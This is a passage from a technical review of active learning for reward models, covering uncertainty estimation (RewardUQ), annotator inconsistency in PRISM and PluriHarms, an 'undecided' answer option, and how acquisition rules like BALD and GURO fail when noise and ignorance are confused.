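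However, the anchor labels came from a language-model judge or an existing reward model, not from people. The judge or reward model gave each response an overall score, and Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at fixed quantiles of these scores. Their proof assumes that the grades and the comparisons reflect the same spread of opinion. One judge's scores can't show how much people differ, so the learned variance may instead reflect how much the judge's scores vary among responses that look similar to the model.

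The higher accuracy may also come partly from the judges' knowledge of quality, which the models without anchors did not receive. A better test would be to collect grades from the people who compare the responses, or to check whether the predicted variances are largest where annotators disagree most. Even then, s would describe only how people's valuations vary, so an active learner would still need a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

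### How good are the estimates of ignorance?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways for a reward model to estimate its epistemic uncertainty:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model;
- an ensemble of adapters that modify the language model itself;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of a DPO-trained model on each pass and measures how much the rewards change; and
- a Bayesian version of the last layer.

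The researchers trained models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. Each model predicted an interval of plausible rewards for each response. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals for the two responses did not overlap. The main score rose with confident correct predictions and fell with confident wrong ones.

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model had a larger effect than the choice between these methods, and both did much better with a language model already trained as a reward model than with a general-purpose one. According to *RewardUQ*, most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so some of BALD's poor results on language-model data may be due to bad uncertainty estimates that a different starting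 model could have improved.

For the two models the researchers examined most closely (0.6 and 4 billion parameters), the calibration error was below 0.1 for the predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for the bounds around them. The error for the bounds counts only bounds that are too narrow, so the low figure is less impressive than it looks. A model that gave every pair a range from 0% to 100% would have an error of zero.

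The ranges are also probably too wide for similar responses, because the calculation adds the uncertainties of the two rewards, as InfoMax does. In the earlier example of two near-identical answers, the gap between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.32, but this calculation would in effect use 2.

The Bayesian last layer has a different weakness. To save computing time, it omits the factor p(1 − p) when calculating how much information each past label provides. A label on a pair with 97% agreement therefore counts as much as one on an evenly split pair, although the evenly split pair provides nearly nine times as much information for the same difference in features. A learner that used these estimates could become too certain about what it learned from high-agreement pairs.

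None of these measures tests whether a model can tell noise from ignorance. Suppose a model has correctly learned that people are evenly split on a pair. It gives the two responses equal rewards, so their intervals overlap however narrow they are, and the prediction counts as unconfident, just as it would if the model had learned nothing about the pair. A proper test would require many human answers per pair, so that researchers could compare the model's uncertainty about the share of people who prefer each response with the actual error in its estimate.

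### Asking more people, and asking them again

Several answers to the same pair help to separate a real split from chance. Suppose that people are either evenly split on a pair or divided 90–10. Four annotators will divide two to two 37.5% of the time in the first case but only 5% of the time in the second. A three-to-one result is much less informative, because its probability is 50% in the first case and 30% in the second. With ten annotators, a learner could call a pair clear if at least eight agree. It would then misclassify about 11% of the evenly split pairs and 7% of the 90–10 pairs.

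Asking the same people again can show whether each person's answer is firm, which adding more annotators cannot do. The rate at which people agree with their own earlier answers, minus the rate at which different people agree with each other, is twice the variance of people's individual probabilities of choosing A. This difference is 48 percentage points for the population split in the earlier table of causes and zero for a near-tie.

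In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for repeated judgments by the same annotator. PRISM contains ratings of language models' replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, both on a 100-point scale. The researchers called two ratings of similar items inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of the 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (20%) and 240 of the 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

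The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because the prompts in 392 of its pairs differed in how harmful they were. Among the 281 pairs with equivalent prompts, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, compared with an overall rate of 20%. Both figures can be right only if the annotators with rates of 56% or more, who make up at least half of the total, supplied at most about a third of the pairs. Many of the individual rates are therefore probably based on very few judgments.

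To find out why people changed their ratings, the researchers read 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given identical replies different ratings. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator probably had no real preference to report. For example, one person rated a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, the annotator seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot from whatever considerations came to mind. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one like a genuine but unsettled view. The 44 cases included only differences of at least 15 points, so they suggest why people are inconsistent but not how often.

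In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, so inconsistency did more than add random error. The limits of the scale may explain part of this gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting them would produce a better reward model. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so a project would probably have to repeat some questions to find out who is reliable.

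For pairwise choices, about 20 repeats per annotator might be enough for a rough check. Someone who chooses the better item 90% of the time will repeat their answer 82% of the time, compared with 50.5% for someone who chooses it 55% of the time. With 20 repeats, the standard error of each repeat rate is about 10 percentage points. The repeated pairs should be ones most people find easy, shown far enough apart that annotators forget their first answers.

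Repeat labels can also miss differences in how annotators interpret a criterion. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may be consistent while judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to detect this.

### Letting people say that they are undecided

Flanigan and Si showed in simulations that an "undecided" option reduces the number of questions needed. They also give some evidence that people experience this kind of indecision. In interviews, 18 of 20 participants showed at least one sign of it when answering three comparisons.

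Their simulations measured how much the option could help. A simulated person chose between candidates described by five features, and the learner had to find the weight the person gave each feature. In every round, the learner drew 50 random questions and asked the one with the highest BALD score. The person was indifferent if the weighted differences between the candidates added up to less than a threshold, and conflicted if the differences in each direction cancelled out to within a second threshold.

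The table shows averages over 40 sets of true weights, with both thresholds at 0.4. The error in the weights can range from 0 to 2. The loss is the average share of the available utility that the learner's choices would give up.

| Treatment of indecision | Error in the weights after 100 questions | Loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The person always chooses, with Bradley-Terry noise | 0.16 | 1.2% |
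| The learner discards undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |
| The learner uses undecided answers | 0.014 | 0.03% |

The learner that used undecided answers got its error below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced choices, the error was still three times as high after 100 questions, even though the learner's model of the person was exactly right. The learner that discarded undecided answers did worst, partly because the remaining answers were not a random sample.

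When undecided people had to choose anyway, the amount of utility the learner lost depended on how they chose. In tests with both thresholds at 0.25, the learner lost 0.5% of the available utility on average and 21% in the worst case when people tossed a coin. It lost 2.6% on average and 39% in the worst case when they favoured candidates similar to themselves. Coin tosses mainly add noise, but repeating the question would not expose a consistent bias, because it looks like a preference.

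The savings are probably overstated. The simulated person applied the same thresholds to every question, but real people, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge, might choose "undecided" to save effort. They also note that the option may help less when the learner picks questions at random. At the highest thresholds, where indecision was very common, forced choices gave better results than the undecided option.

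### When the estimates are wrong

The effect of a wrong estimate depends on the acquisition rule. Suppose a learner predicts 50% for two pairs. On one, the settled pair, it has already established that people are evenly split. On the other, the open pair, its uncertainty about the share of people who prefer the first option should have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With correct estimates, BALD gives the open pair about 0.12 bits and the settled pair zero, and GURO also selects the open pair. The discounted-noise score, which adds back a fifth of the noise, is 0.082 for the open pair and 0.050 for the settled pair. Entropy sampling gives both pairs 1 bit.

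If the learner has the two estimates swapped, BALD and GURO select the settled pair and give the open pair a score of zero. The discounted-noise score also favours the settled pair, but it gives the open pair 0.050. That is higher than the 0.026 for a pair with a prediction of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so the learner may return to the open pair later. Entropy sampling is unaffected because it doesn't use the estimates.

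With BALD and GURO, mistaking ignorance for noise is harder to correct than mistaking noise for ignorance. If the settled pair is selected by mistake, new labels will normally reduce its estimated uncertainty, so the waste is limited unless the estimate comes from an error that labels don't affect. The open pair is passed over when its uncertainty is mistaken for noise, so it receives no labels that could reveal the mistake.

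| Rule | If the learner mistakes noise for ignorance | If the learner mistakes ignorance for noise |
|---|---|---|
| BALD | Selects pairs whose answers are unpredictable but uninformative, until their estimated uncertainty falls | Passes over pairs that it could still learn from, and may never collect the labels that would correct the estimate |
| GURO | Wastes labels as BALD does, with a stronger preference for evenly split pairs | Passes over informative pairs as BALD does, so near-ties may stay in the wrong order |
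| Entropy sampling | Selects evenly split pairs, as it would with correct estimates | Still selects pairs predicted near 50%, including those worth asking about |
| Discounted-noise score | Overvalues noisy pairs, which already receive a permanent bonus | Undervalues informative pairs, but the bonus for noise may still lead to their selection |
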